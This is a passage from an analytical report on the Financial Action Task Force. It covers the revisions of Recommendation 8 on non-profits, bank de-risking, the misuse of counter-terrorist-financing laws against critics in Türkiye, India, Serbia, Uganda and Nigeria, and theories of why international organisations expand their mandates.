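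Outside pressure can also advance useful reforms. James criticizes the haste, but she credits the FATF's deadlines with reviving South African rules on company ownership that had been stuck for years. She had good reason to want those rules, because her group had exposed many corruption scandals involving shell companies.

South Africa's parliament is now considering another such bill, which again amends five acts. It would let the Financial Intelligence Centre carry out "lifestyle audits" at the request of other public bodies, even where nobody suspects a crime. These audits compare how people live with their lawful income. No Recommendation seems to require them. In August 2026 the Law Society objected that a body could request an audit just because it had "an interest in" the information. The Treasury agreed to require a legal entitlement instead but rejected most of the other safeguards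 the society wanted, according to Moonstone's *Treasury holds largely firm on AML Bill after public submissions* (2026).

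## Recommendation 8 and non-profit organisations

The South African dispute over registering non-profits arose from Recommendation 8, on which assessors had rated the country non-compliant in 2021. The FATF adopted the rule in October 2001, as Special Recommendation VIII, to stop terrorists from using charities to raise or move money. It rewrote the rule in 2016 and again in 2023, both times after complaints that it was harming lawful organisations.

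### The evidence behind the rule

In the 2001 text, reprinted by International Information Programs, the FATF called non-profits "particularly vulnerable" and told countries to ensure that terrorists could not misuse them. It cited no figures. In its later *Interpretative Note to Special Recommendation VIII*, it explained that charities enjoy public trust, often handle a lot of cash, sometimes work near conflicts and may face little government oversight. These are plausible reasons to think that abuse would be easy, but they don't show that it is common. As evidence of actual abuse, the FATF wrote only that the campaign against terrorist financing had "unfortunately demonstrated" it.

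The claim had some basis. Fatima Alsancak and Stephen Reimer write in *FATF's Recommendation 8*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, that the 9/11 Commission found al-Qaeda had raised substantial sums by infiltrating charities, mostly in the Gulf, and had run charities of its own. But the FATF had written its rule well before the Commission reported, and had applied it to non-profits everywhere.

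A 2014 FATF study identified 102 cases of abuse, according to *Chronology of Key Global Coalition Inputs and Revisions to FATF documents*, a timeline by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law. Colombia alone has counted 132,368 organisations that might fall under the rule, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *From Reform to Implementation* (2026). The 102 cases can't be turned into a rate because some abuse surely goes undetected, but they are weak evidence for treating a whole sector as dangerous.

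The study was more useful on where the risk lies. The FATF's *Public Consultation on the Revision of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 8* summarised its finding that the most attractive targets are aid groups working close to an active terrorist threat, because of the resources they handle, the area they cover and the vulnerable people they reach. A charity that delivers food in Somalia would therefore be a more attractive target than a village choir.

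### Four versions of one rule

| Version | Which organisations | What states should do | What states should not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Non-profits in general | Review their laws and ensure that terrorists cannot misuse non-profits | No limit in the rule |
| 2012, with its note | The same, but the detailed duties fall on organisations with much of the sector's money and foreign work | License or register them, and make them publish who runs them, issue accounts, check whom they help and keep records | Disrupt or discourage legitimate charity |
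| 2016 | Those the country has identified as vulnerable | Apply focused and proportionate measures | Apply one set of rules to all, or breach human rights law |
| 2023 | Those that meet the FATF's definition | Identify them, assess their risks and match any measures to those risks | Unduly disrupt legitimate work, or impose burdens out of proportion to the risk |

The FATF had already set out most of the 2012 duties in its note to the 2001 rule. In the 2012 text of *Recommendation 8*, it told countries to find out which types of non-profit were at risk, but it applied the detailed duties to organisations with a large share of the sector's money and foreign activity, so size mattered more than risk. For example, a big medical charity with research programmes abroad had to comply, while a small group sending cash to a war zone might not.

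One of those duties was a "know your beneficiaries" rule, which required charities to make their best efforts to confirm the identity and good standing of the people they helped. Banks do something similar with new customers, but a charity may be helping a refugee who has lost her papers. The FATF later explained in a footnote that charities did not have to identify every individual.

Under the 2012 note, non-profits "should be licensed or registered", but in 2016 the FATF also made registration only an example of what a country could require. In its 2023 *Public Consultation on draft amendment text*, the FATF acknowledged that some countries might have read the examples as compulsory because they were in the official note. It put such examples in the non-binding *Best Practices Paper on Combating the Terrorist Financing Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* (2023) instead, next to a list of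 measures that go against Recommendation 8.

The 2023 text requires countries to start from a definition that has barely changed since the first note. A non-profit is an organisation that "primarily engages in raising or disbursing funds" for charitable, religious, educational or similar purposes. The rule probably doesn't cover the choir, because it mainly sings, even if it gives a concert for the local hospital every December. The food charity is covered, but its government must still assess the risk before deciding what, if anything, to require of it.

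The protection for lawful charities also moved in 2023, from the note to the Recommendation itself, where assessors are unlikely to overlook it. The 2012 note said that measures "should not disrupt or discourage legitimate charitable activities". The new wording rules out only "unduly disrupting" them, as the full text in ECNL's *Navigating 2023 Changes of FATF Recommendation 8 and Best Practice Paper* (2023) shows, so a government can argue that its restrictions are not undue.

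### How the non-profits got the text changed

Alsancak and Reimer think it took non-profits almost ten years to trace their problems to the FATF. A group of them first met FATF officials in April 2013 and won small changes to the guidance, the FATF's least formal text on the subject. In spring 2015, 70 organisations from 28 countries commented on a full rewrite of that guidance. The FATF accepted many of their points, finished the rewrite in June, and agreed to meet non-profits every year.

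The campaigners, now organised as the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, then cited the new guidance to press for changes to the older texts. In late 2015 they persuaded the FATF to reopen the interpretive note. In January 2016, 123 organisations from 46 countries asked the FATF to reopen the Recommendation as well. Their letter, carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs call for revision of recommendations by inter-govt. body tackling terrorist financing* (2016), argued that the Recommendation had to match the risk-based approach in the note and the guidance, and that it rested on an "unproven assumption".

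The FATF agreed in February, held a consultation meeting in April and adopted the new text at its June plenary in South Korea. In *NPOs applaud important changes in Financial Action Task Force (FATF) policy* (2016), the coalition welcomed the removal of the phrase "particularly vulnerable". The FATF's stated reason, in its table of amendments, was that the note had to be brought into line with the 2014 study and the 2015 guidance. The coalition's earlier success with the guidance had made the old rule hard to defend.

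The new text came five months after the letter. The informality that had let the FATF expand so quickly in 2001 also let it correct the mistake fairly quickly, once its members accepted that it was a mistake.

The second campaign went more slowly. By 2021 the coalition had more than 300 member networks and organisations, according to *Can stakeholder dialogues help solve financial access restrictions faced by non-profit organizations* (2021). The FATF decided in June 2022 to consider another revision, consulted the public in summer 2023 and approved the text that October. The FATF said in the plenary's outcome document that misapplication of its standards had had a "chilling effect" on charitable and humanitarian work, as quoted in the coalition's *Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and new best practices*. It had already reached much the same conclusion in its own study.

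### The FATF's 2021 review

That study examined four harms: de-risking, financial exclusion, undue targeting of non-profits and the curtailment of human rights. The FATF published a summary, *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021), which it did not present as a formal position.

Governments had subjected non-profits to intrusive supervision, cut off their funding and bank accounts, and closed or expelled them. The FATF accepted that some governments had misapplied its standards by mistake and others on purpose. Most countries had not adequately assessed the risks to their non-profits. In a UN questionnaire, fewer than half of the states that replied described their approach as both risk-based and consistent with human rights.

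The FATF also found fault with its own evaluations. Assessors usually noted whether a country's measures were based on risk, but seldom asked whether they were proportionate. They graded the treatment of non-profits together with the freezing of terrorists' assets, and the grade seems to have depended on the freezes. A country could therefore burden its charities needlessly with little effect on its grade, but risked failing Recommendation 8 if it left them alone. One exception was Australia, which assessors criticised for judging its whole non-profit sector to be at risk without working out which part was.

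The FATF calls the problem "misapplication" of its standard. That fits Nicaragua, where the government used a 2022 law to close human rights groups under the guise of compliance, and South Africa, which planned to register every non-profit six years after the FATF had made registration an example rather than a requirement. It fits the years before 2016 much less well, because a government that made its large charities register then was following the note, despite the footnote that South African campaigners later cited. Alsancak and Reimer accuse the FATF of refusing to take responsibility for the results of its rules, and they have a strong case for the period before 2016.

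### The charity's bank account

Most charities feel the effects through their banks. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall surveyed about 300 American non-profits that work abroad. Roughly two-thirds reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers, higher fees and demands for extra documents. Far fewer had lost an account or failed to open one.

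A slow transfer can leave a clinic without fuel. The survey does not show how much of this was due to the FATF, since a charity rarely learns why its money is late and the bank may have been checking American sanctions lists. De-risking also affects payments within countries. Researchers have found it in Brazil, Mexico and Ireland, and several Muslim charities in Britain have lost their accounts over the years.

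An example with invented but reasonable figures shows why this happens. A small charity feeds people in Somalia. Its bank earns €1,500 a year from the account and spends €1,000 checking payments to the charity's local partners, for a profit of €500. If a payment reached al-Shabaab and the bank had missed clear warnings, it might be fined €20 million. The account is therefore worth keeping only if the chance of such a fine is below one in 40,000 a year. No compliance officer can estimate a chance that small, so the safe decision is to close the account.

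Now suppose the bank's supervisor expects more thorough checks and the cost doubles to €2,000. The bank then loses €500 a year even with no chance of a fine. It can raise its fees, which was one of the American charities' complaints, or end the relationship.

In its 2021 review the FATF concluded that profitability was the main driver of de-risking and that the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing were not the main cause. The first part is probably right. But the two causes are hard to separate, because the cost of the checks is part of what makes the account unprofitable, and the FATF itself noted that high compliance costs can directly affect profits. (Some of those costs have nothing to do with its standards.)

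A bank may look carefully at the Somali charity, decide that it is honest and still close its account because the account loses money. The FATF's definition of de-risking excludes this case, even though the charity is left without an account.

This also explains why a better Recommendation 8 may do little to help charities with banks. The rule covers how governments treat non-profits, and changing it doesn't raise banks' fees or reduce the fines they fear. The humanitarian exemption of June 2026 may do more, though NRC, a Norwegian aid organisation, had also asked for safeguards in the rule on the terrorist financing offence.

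### Law and practice by 2026

The corrected text has changed the law in some countries, and there is little sign yet that it has changed how banks behave.

The older ratings were poor. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, only one of 18 Latin American countries was fully compliant with Recommendation 8 in the last round of evaluations. Four were rated substantially effective in the wider area that covers non-profits, though that grade depends heavily on asset freezes. These ratings mostly reflect how countries applied the earlier texts, so they are a baseline for the 2023 revision and don't measure its effects.

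The current round has only just begun to test the revision. Austria and Singapore were the first countries to achieve full compliance. Austria found that about 1,200 organisations, less than 1% of its associations, met the FATF's definition, and considered 80 of them at risk. Costa Rica used a different method and counted 24,119 organisations that might be covered. The gap is partly due to the definition, which includes any "good works". The FATF's secretariat has declined to say what counts as good works because the answer varies by country. A government that wants to regulate widely can still find some support in the text.

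Other countries have made more limited changes. In a 2025 risk assessment, Spain judged different types of non-profit separately and gave credit for voluntary schemes that certify well-run charities. Nigerian campaigners got non-profits removed from the list of organisations that must carry out checks against financial crime. Complaints also arise in rich democracies. Before Canada's evaluation, a coalition of 44 civil society groups warned the FATF of disproportionate scrutiny, according to the coalition's *Mutual Evaluation* page.

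In June 2025 the FATF created a procedure for dealing with countries that misuse its standards against non-profits while under follow-up or on the grey list. The coalition had long wanted this because much of the documented suppression happens at these stages, according to its *Key outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society* (2025).

But starting the procedure requires a FATF member and a second party, which can be another member, a member of a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank. Non-profits can't start it, so a charity has to persuade two such parties to accuse a government. UN human rights experts have called for civil society to have a role, as the coalition reports in *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism*.

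Charities can also write to assessors before a visit, but MONEYVAL, the European regional body, passes their submissions to the country under assessment and identifies the senders, according to its own paper, *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*. It has no procedure for telling charities whether anyone used their information. An organisation that fears its government has good reason not to write, so assessors may hear least from charities in the countries where the abuse is worst.

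Guatemala's new anti-money-laundering law, in force since 17 June 2026, shows how a government can respect Recommendation 8 and still make it harder for charities to get bank accounts. The law does not require non-profits to file suspicious transaction reports or run customer checks on their donors, which is what the FATF wants. But it requires banks to apply enhanced checks to any non-profit that receives state or foreign money, whatever its individual risk. These checks raise the bank's costs of serving a small charity with a foreign donor but bring in no extra income, which gives the bank another reason to refuse the account.

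## Counter-terrorist-financing laws used against journalists, dissidents and opposition groups

Some governments have deliberately used financial crime laws against their critics. The FATF's part in this is disputed. It may have required the measure a government used, or it may have asked for something narrower, which the government used as a pretext to go further. It is also possible that the government would have acted against the same people anyway, under whatever law was available. If the FATF required the measure, it can solve the problem by changing its standard, but a better standard would do little to stop a government that would have acted anyway.

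### Türkiye's Law 7262

On 16 December 2020 the Turkish parliament received a bill on preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It passed the bill 11 days later as Law 7262, which took effect on 31 December. Only about six of the law's 43 articles concern proliferation. Another 11 tighten control over associations and fundraising, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Adoption of the Law on Preventing Financing of Proliferation*.

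The new law's proliferation articles addressed a gap that FATF had identified. FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 7, which covers UN proliferation sanctions. The law bans collecting or providing funds in breach of those sanctions, as the law firm ELIG Gürkaynak explains in *New Law to Fight Against Proliferation of Financing Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

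The FATF had also rated Türkiye partially compliant on non-profits. According to Amnesty International's *Weaponizing Counterterrorism* (2021), it asked for "focused and proportionate measures" for organisations at risk of terrorist abuse. The government instead took new powers over associations in general:

- If prosecutors charge an association's officers with financing terrorism, laundering money or drug offences committed through its activities, the interior minister can suspend them without asking a judge. If that is not enough, the minister can suspend the association's activities, and a court then has 48 hours to confirm or reject the decision.
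- Anyone convicted of financing terrorism loses the right to hold office in an association.
- Officials must inspect associations regularly, at least once every three years. Before, they had needed a specific decision or complaint. Associations have to hand over whatever the inspectors request, even if data protection law would otherwise forbid it, and refusing can mean up to a year in prison.
- The authorities can order an association to take down an unauthorised online appeal for money and ask a judge to block the page if they can't reach the organiser within 24 hours.

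A birdwatching club in Turkey now needs a permit to collect donations through its website, and can be fined up to 200,000 lira (about €9,300 in 2023) if it doesn't have one. If a sister club in Germany sends it €200 for binoculars, the Turkish club has to notify the authorities. Both rules apply whether or not anyone thinks such clubs finance terrorism.

The government had some justification for raising the fines. Before 2020 the maximum for collecting aid without permission was 700 lira, about €32, and in 2019 the FATF criticised many of Türkiye's penalties as too low to deter anyone. It therefore asked for higher fines, but not for rules that apply to every association.

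In an opinion published in July 2021, the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, found that Turkey's law went beyond the FATF's recommendations by covering all associations, whatever they do, according to BGNES's *Turkey anti-terrorism law has far-reaching consequences for human rights*. The Council's human rights commissioner had already asked Ankara to halt the law, as Agence Europe reported in *Dunja Mijatović calls on Ankara to suspend implementation* (2021). The Turkish authorities replied that they were following the FATF. The main opposition party asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the law, and the court agreed in March 2021 to hear the case.

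### Whom the inspectors visited

Türkiye has more than 100,000 associations. In 2021 and 2022, officials classed 115 of them as high-risk and 1,011 as medium-risk, and inspected all of these for terrorist financing and money laundering. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2023) mentions fines for failing to give notice before sending aid abroad, failing to report changes of officers and keeping poor records. Nothing in the FATF's account suggests that the associations fined for these paperwork offences had given money to terrorists.

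Inspectors also visited low-risk associations, with letters of assignment that expressly excluded terrorist financing from the inspection. Parliament had passed the law to meet standards on terrorist financing, but the inspections it introduced don't cover terrorist financing at the vast majority of associations.

Rights groups suspect that the inspections serve another purpose. The *Briefing Note on Law No.7262 in Turkey*, from the international anti-torture coalition OMCT, cites Amnesty interviews in which organisations said auditors concentrated on their foreign funding. Inspectors visited one LGBTI+ group four times in 18 months. Organisations did not receive the results, so they could not correct any problems the inspectors found. In 2019, the government's financial intelligence unit, MASAK, had written that it knew of no case in which terrorists had targeted a rights or advocacy group.

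Türkiye told the FATF that, as of mid-2023, it had not used the power to suspend officers. An unused power can still make people cautious, especially in a country where terrorism trials take years. Police detained Taner Kılıç, the chair of Amnesty's Turkish section, in June 2017. He spent 14 months in jail, and in 2020 a court convicted him of belonging to a terrorist organisation, largely over an app that police experts could not find on his phone. A court acquitted him in June 2023. The new power would not have applied to him, because he was charged with membership rather than financing. But a treasurer charged with financing could be suspended for as long as his case lasted, without being convicted.

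The Turkish government has made more use of asset freezes. In December 2021 it froze the Turkish assets of 770 people, whom it had chosen itself and accused of links to terrorism. Hundreds of them were alleged followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom the government blamed for the 2016 coup attempt. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Report shows how tools to fight terrorist financing help authoritarian gov'ts punish opponents* summarises a study by Solidarity with Others, a Belgian rights group, of how such measures are used against opponents abroad.

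### The grey list and the 2026 evaluation

The FATF put Türkiye on its grey list in October 2021 despite Law 7262, mainly because of weak supervision in sectors such as banking and property. It also urged the government to supervise non-profits according to risk.

A month later the FATF refused to raise Türkiye's grade on non-profits because the changes were not targeted or proportionate enough. It raised the grade to largely compliant in July 2023, after officials had started to sort associations by risk, train them and ask for their views. It did not award the top grade because it still found some of the law's provisions, including the new penalties and the sector-wide notification duties, "disproportionate given Türkiye's risk and context".

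Türkiye came off the grey list in June 2024. In the ratings the FATF (2026) published on 23 September, it is compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations. It is only partially compliant with Recommendation 7, on proliferation sanctions, and Recommendation 8, on non-profits. Türkiye had passed a proliferation-financing law nearly six years earlier, which it used to regulate associations.

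The lower grade on non-profits doesn't prove that their treatment got worse after 2023. Assessors were applying a version of Recommendation 8 that the FATF had rewritten in the meantime, so they may have failed the same rules for associations that would have passed under the old wording.

After the evaluation, Türkiye's finance ministry saw no strategic deficiencies and no danger of a return to the grey list, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. But the FATF rated Türkiye substantially effective in three of 11 areas and moderately effective in the rest, including the area that covers non-profits. Türkiye is in enhanced follow-up and has three years to complete a roadmap.

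Financial investigators have also played a part in a much bigger political case. In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival, on corruption charges. The authorities cited financial-crime reports when they took control of a construction company he partly owned. The government says the courts act independently. The case didn't depend on Law 7262, since MASAK could already examine bank records and prosecutors could ask for seizures.

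### India

Indian authorities have used three main laws against rights groups and media. The Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, or UAPA, covers terrorism and raising money for it. The Prevention of Money Laundering Act lets the Enforcement Directorate, a financial-crime agency, freeze property before trial. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires organisations to get government permission before accepting money from abroad.

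India's Enforcement Directorate froze the bank accounts of Amnesty International India in September 2020, a few weeks after Amnesty had accused the Delhi police of taking part in deadly riots. The organisation could not pay its staff and stopped work that month. The home ministry said that Amnesty's British arm had got around the foreign-funding law by sending money to Indian companies as investment. Amnesty denied wrongdoing and called the freeze a reprisal. In 2022 the Directorate fined the Indian organisation more than 500 million rupees under foreign-exchange law and filed a money-laundering case.

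The charge that the organisation had broken the foreign-funding law deserved an answer in court, but the freeze shut the organisation down before any court had decided whether the charge was true.

In October 2023 Delhi police searched the homes of dozens of journalists connected with NewsClick, a news site critical of the government, and arrested its founder, Prabir Purkayastha. They accused him under the UAPA of taking money to spread Chinese propaganda, and the charges included raising funds for terrorism. The Supreme Court ordered his release in May 2024 because the police had not given him the grounds for his arrest in writing. It did not rule on the accusations.

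Investigators arrested the Kashmiri rights defender Khurram Parvez in November 2021, partly over alleged terrorist financing, and he then spent years in jail without a verdict. Under the UAPA, a judge has to refuse bail if the accusations look true on their face, so a defendant can serve the equivalent of a long sentence before trial.

India joined the FATF in 2010, and two years later the government told parliament that it had to amend the UAPA to keep promises it had made on joining. Some of the changes concerned terrorist financing, as the FATF wanted. Another lengthened a government ban on an "unlawful" association from two years to five, although no FATF Recommendation sets the length of such bans. In July 2022 the Supreme Court relied partly on India's commitments to the FATF when it upheld very strict bail rules in money-laundering cases, although no Recommendation sets conditions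 for bail.

The foreign-funding law predates the FATF by 13 years. Indira Gandhi's government passed the first version in 1976, during a state of emergency. In 2020 parliament tightened it by barring organisations from passing foreign grants on to others and requiring them to receive the money through one branch of a state bank in New Delhi. The Supreme Court upheld those changes in 2022. In September 2025, the day after four people died during protests in Ladakh, the home ministry used the law to cancel the licence of an education group founded by the activist Sonam Wangchuk, citing irregularities in the group's accounts.

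In its evaluation of India, published in September 2024, the FATF rated the country partially compliant on non-profits. It told India to base its measures on risk and to do more to inform organisations about terrorist financing. That advice would spare small charities needless paperwork, but it would not help an organisation whose accounts the Enforcement Directorate has already frozen. India's overall result placed it in regular follow-up, the lightest form of monitoring. In June 2026 the FATF chose Vivek Aggarwal, a former head of the Indian delegation, as its next vice-president.

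### Serbia, Uganda and Nigeria in 2020

Three other governments turned to bank accounts within a few months of one another.

| | Serbia | Uganda | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Financial intelligence unit's right to request bank data on suspicion of laundering or terrorist financing | Financial intelligence unit's power to stop transactions | Central bank's application to a court for a freeze |
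| Target | 37 organisations and 20 people, including investigative journalists | Two civil society networks, then a human rights lawyer | 20 accounts linked to protests against police violence |
| Stated reason | Checking the non-profit sector's exposure to terrorist financing | Suspected terrorist financing; money laundering in the lawyer's case | Suspected terrorist financing |
| Outcome | No known charges | Accounts released after the election; charge against the lawyer dropped | Court lifted the freeze in February 2021 |

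Journalists in Serbia learned in July 2020 that the financial intelligence unit had asked banks for their transactions since the start of 2019. The request covered the investigative outlets KRIK and BIRN, among others. Officials described it as routine work on the risks to non-profits. But the unit had used a power that requires grounds for suspicion, and a general study of a sector doesn't provide grounds to suspect anyone in particular. If the aim was research, the unit could have asked the banks for anonymous totals. KRIK's reporters also had to worry that officials could see whom they had paid.

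In February 2025, during months of mass protests against corruption, Serbian police searched the offices of several civic groups, including the election monitor CRTA. This time prosecutors suspected misuse and laundering of American aid money, and they cited statements by US officials about USAID, the American aid agency. The authorities did not need to mention the FATF's rules on non-profits.

In December 2020, about six weeks before a tense presidential election, Ugandan authorities froze the accounts of the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network, which both worked on elections. Officers then arrested Nicholas Opiyo, a lawyer who defended government critics, and prosecutors charged him with laundering $340,000. His organisation said the money was an ordinary grant. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2021. The two groups also got their accounts back, but only after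 going the whole campaign without access to their money.

In October 2020, banks in Nigeria blocked the accounts of people connected with the #EndSARS protests. The central bank did not obtain a court order until 4 November, and the judge granted it without hearing the account holders. One of the accounts belonged to Gatefield, a company that had supported journalists covering the protests. The central bank agreed in February 2021 to end the freeze, so no court tested whether it had evidence of terrorist financing. Some organisers had meanwhile switched to collecting donations in bitcoin, which made the money harder for the authorities to follow.

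### Required, a pretext, or coming anyway

None of these governments could fairly claim that the FATF required them to treat their critics as they did. The FATF required Türkiye to write proliferation sanctions into law and had asked for stiffer fines. It also expects every country to have a financial intelligence unit and the means to freeze assets. But it did not ask Türkiye to inspect birdwatchers, and it had no say over whom Nigeria's central bank accused.

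The evidence that the FATF served as a pretext is strongest in Türkiye. The bill's official justification cites the FATF's 2019 report, but the duties on associations go far beyond what that report asked for, and MASAK had found no cases involving rights groups. Parliament also passed the bill in two weeks, which left little time to compare it with the FATF standard. Serbia's reference to the risks of non-profits looks like a pretext too, given how many journalists were on the list. In India, the FATF supplied an argument for parts of the terrorism and money-laundering laws, but it hardly explains the foreign-funding law. Duvar English's *Weaponizing counter-terrorism* cites a study that also names Albania, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Venezuela among the states that used the FATF's recommendations as cover.

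There is also good evidence that several of these governments would have acted anyway. After the 2016 coup attempt, Türkiye closed well over a thousand associations by emergency decree, and prosecuted Kılıç under laws that predate Law 7262. In August 2021 Uganda suspended 54 organisations, including Opiyo's, under its law on non-governmental organisations, without alleging terrorist financing. Nigeria was not on the grey list in 2020, so its central bank had no FATF deadline to meet.

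The FATF still made a difference. A government that already wants to silence a group can do so more quickly and quietly by giving an order to the group's bank than by sending police, and the group may run out of money before a judge looks at the evidence. Uganda created its financial intelligence unit under a 2013 law passed partly to meet FATF standards. The FATF had encouraged the government to set up this system, though it didn't choose the targets and nobody needed to cite it as an excuse.

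An accusation of financing terrorism also frightens banks and donors, since they could be prosecuted themselves if it turned out to be true. A group accused of breaking a registration rule can often find another bank or donor.

### What happens to a country that goes too far

The FATF can criticise a government that misuses its standards and give it a lower rating. But its usual penalty, the grey list, is for countries that do too little, and one poor rating on Recommendation 8 is far from enough to start a listing review. A weak terrorist financing offence counts for more, so a government worried about its ratings still risks more from a law that is too weak than from one that is too strong.

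Nicaragua shows that the FATF's criticism can have little effect. In June 2022, while the country was on the grey list, the FATF said it was strongly concerned that Nicaragua might be misapplying the standards to suppress non-profits. Four months later it took Nicaragua off the list because the government had completed its action plan. The plan covered other weaknesses, and keeping a country listed for something outside its plan would have been unfair by the FATF's usual rules. But the government got the delisting it wanted without reopening the organisations it had closed.

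Türkiye's case went slightly better. In 2021 the FATF refused to raise the country's grade. Soon afterwards officials sorted associations by risk and then asked for a new rating, so the refusal probably encouraged them. They changed how they inspected associations but kept the provisions that the FATF still called disproportionate in 2023.

The FATF's 2025 complaints procedure might add some pressure on Türkiye, which it covers because the country is in follow-up. But non-profits can't start the procedure, and governments that cooperate with Ankara on migration, trade and defence may not want to start it for a Turkish rights group.

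The FATF has some excuse for its caution. Its assessors are mostly financial, legal and police experts, who can't retry NewsClick's case or decide whether a Turkish court was independent. Human rights courts are better placed to do that, though they take years. But assessors could ask simpler questions, such as how many non-profits had their accounts frozen for suspected terrorist financing and how many of those cases ended in a conviction. In Serbia, Uganda and Nigeria, no such case appears to have ended in a conviction.

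## What the expansions have in common and where they differ

Uganda's government used financial checks against groups that worked on elections. The FATF has also used existing checks for new purposes, though with its members' agreement. Its five expansions differ in speed, sponsors and evidence, but all relied on work banks were already doing.

### Five expansions side by side

| | Serious crime | Terrorism | Proliferation | Tax | Recent priorities |
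|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Problems with drugs-only laws | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran, 2006 | Financial crisis of 2008 | No single event |
| Who asked for it | FATF members, about half of which already had wider laws | United States and the G7 | United States and some allies, after Security Council orders | G20 | FATF presidencies and ministers |
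| Instrument | Revised Recommendations, 1996 and 2003 | Eight Special Recommendations | Recommendation 7 | New entry in the list of predicate offences | Studies, priorities and one clarified definition |
| Time from trigger to rule | Six years to a general rule, 13 to a minimum list | Seven weeks | More than five years | More than three years | Existing rules already covered them |
| Evidence at adoption | Members' experience | Very little | A survey of methods and a policy paper | Public consultation and many countries' existing laws | Case studies and rough estimates |
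| Later correction | None to the list | Non-profit rule rewritten in 2016 and 2023, aid exempted from freezes in 2026 | None, though the freezes on Iran lapsed from 2023 to 2025 | None | Simpler checks for low-risk customers, 2025 |

The FATF acted fastest on terrorism, with the least evidence, and has since corrected those rules the most. Haste is probably part of the reason, since the FATF wrote its rule on non-profits without any figures on how often terrorists misused them. But non-profits also formed a coalition and lobbied for a decade. A farm worker whose bank turns her away has no such coalition, so the smaller number of corrections elsewhere doesn't prove that the other rules were better.

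### What a new purpose costs, and who pays

The original drug rules required a lot of new work from governments and banks, and the FATF could reuse all of it for later purposes. The FATF brought in tax crimes by adding one entry to a glossary.

Suppose the FATF publishes a new warning sign that fits one in a thousand customers. A bank with two million customers then has 2,000 cases to review. At €50 each, the reviews cost the bank €100,000, and a thousand such banks would spend €100 million. The government that proposed the study pays for some officials' time and a few meetings. These figures are invented to illustrate a real imbalance. Customers also face higher fees, delayed payments and closed accounts.

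The G7's 2022 sanctions on Russia relied on compliance systems that banks had built over three decades, as CNAS (2022), an American think tank, pointed out. Lawfare, a site on law and security, contrasts the FATF's staff of 65 with hundreds of thousands of compliance professionals, most of them in private firms.

Success with one purpose can also lead governments to add another. Rodriguez Toribio (2022), in *Shades of (in)formality*, a doctoral thesis based on FATF documents and 21 interviews, writes that the United States and some allies wanted proliferation in the FATF's standards after seeing that, on terrorism, the FATF had got countries to comply with Security Council measures better than the Council itself had.

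Even when adding a purpose takes little extra work, it needs a sponsor strong enough to overcome objections. Adding tax crimes would have taken just as little work in 2003, but the FATF left them out.

### Powerful states, officials, real links and crises

Scholars of international organisations disagree about why mandates grow. One explanation is that powerful states want them to, and it fits terrorism well. According to Rodriguez Toribio, the FATF had shown little interest in terrorist financing before September 2001. The US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, then came to its emergency meeting with a plan for special recommendations and for extending self-assessment to every country. The explanation also fits proliferation and tax. It fits less well for environmental crime, which Germany chose during its presidency, and for serious crime, where the FATF mostly caught up with its members'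 laws.

Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, tested this explanation on 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations outside AI and telecommunications shifted their hiring towards that field by about 24 percentage points compared with a control group. This happened only where the member with the largest economy had made AI more of a priority. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, development organisations in which the United States had the largest economy cut their focus on climate by about 26 points. The fall across all US-dominated organisations was about nine points and not statistically significant.

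Liu judged which governments cared about an issue mostly by counting mentions in UN speeches. Liu classed the United States, China and Indonesia as not giving priority to governing AI internationally, although all three had mentioned AI. Hiring is also a poor guide to the FATF, because national delegates agree its rules. A FATF rule probably outlasts its sponsor's interest more easily than a job vacancy does, because removing a rule takes consensus. The low grade the FATF gave the United States on company ownership in 2026 is one example.

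Another explanation is that officials and professionals expand their own field. The Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics* describes a project testing this idea on UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which moved into bioethics by recruiting outside experts. Hülsse (2007), in *Creating Demand for Global Governance*, uses the FATF's annual reports to make a related argument. The FATF first presented laundering as part of the drug problem, then as part of crime in general, and after 2001 as something that helps terrorists. It even argued that countries with no laundering problem needed rules, because launderers driven out of other places might move there. Hülsse did not test whether any government was persuaded, so the study is better evidence of how the FATF argued for its rules than of why they spread.

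Compliance staff also have an interest in growth. Tsingou (2018), in *New Governors on the Block*, interviewed 41 people who worked on laundering controls and found that compliance departments had readily taken on corruption, fraud and tax. The largest professional association for compliance staff had about 45,000 members by 2017, more than double the number at the start of the decade. But the association was founded only in 2002, after the FATF had taken on serious crime and terrorism. A former official at a European development bank told Rodriguez Toribio that in the mid-1990s the banks found laundering rules "the most boring subject". Professional interests therefore explain the growth of compliance work inside banks better than they explain why the FATF chose its purposes.

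The rules may also have grown because the crimes are connected. *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002) describes how governments came to treat laundering as a global problem in the 1990s, as more problems became linked to illicit finance. The connections are real, since tax evaders and North Korean banks both use shell companies. In a reply to a critic, Hülsse (2009) denied that laundering is an objective problem at all. That goes too far, since a heroin gang can use its profits to buy more heroin whatever the FATF calls the practice. But nearly every profitable crime has some such link, so the connections don't explain why the FATF added tax in 2012 rather than 2003.

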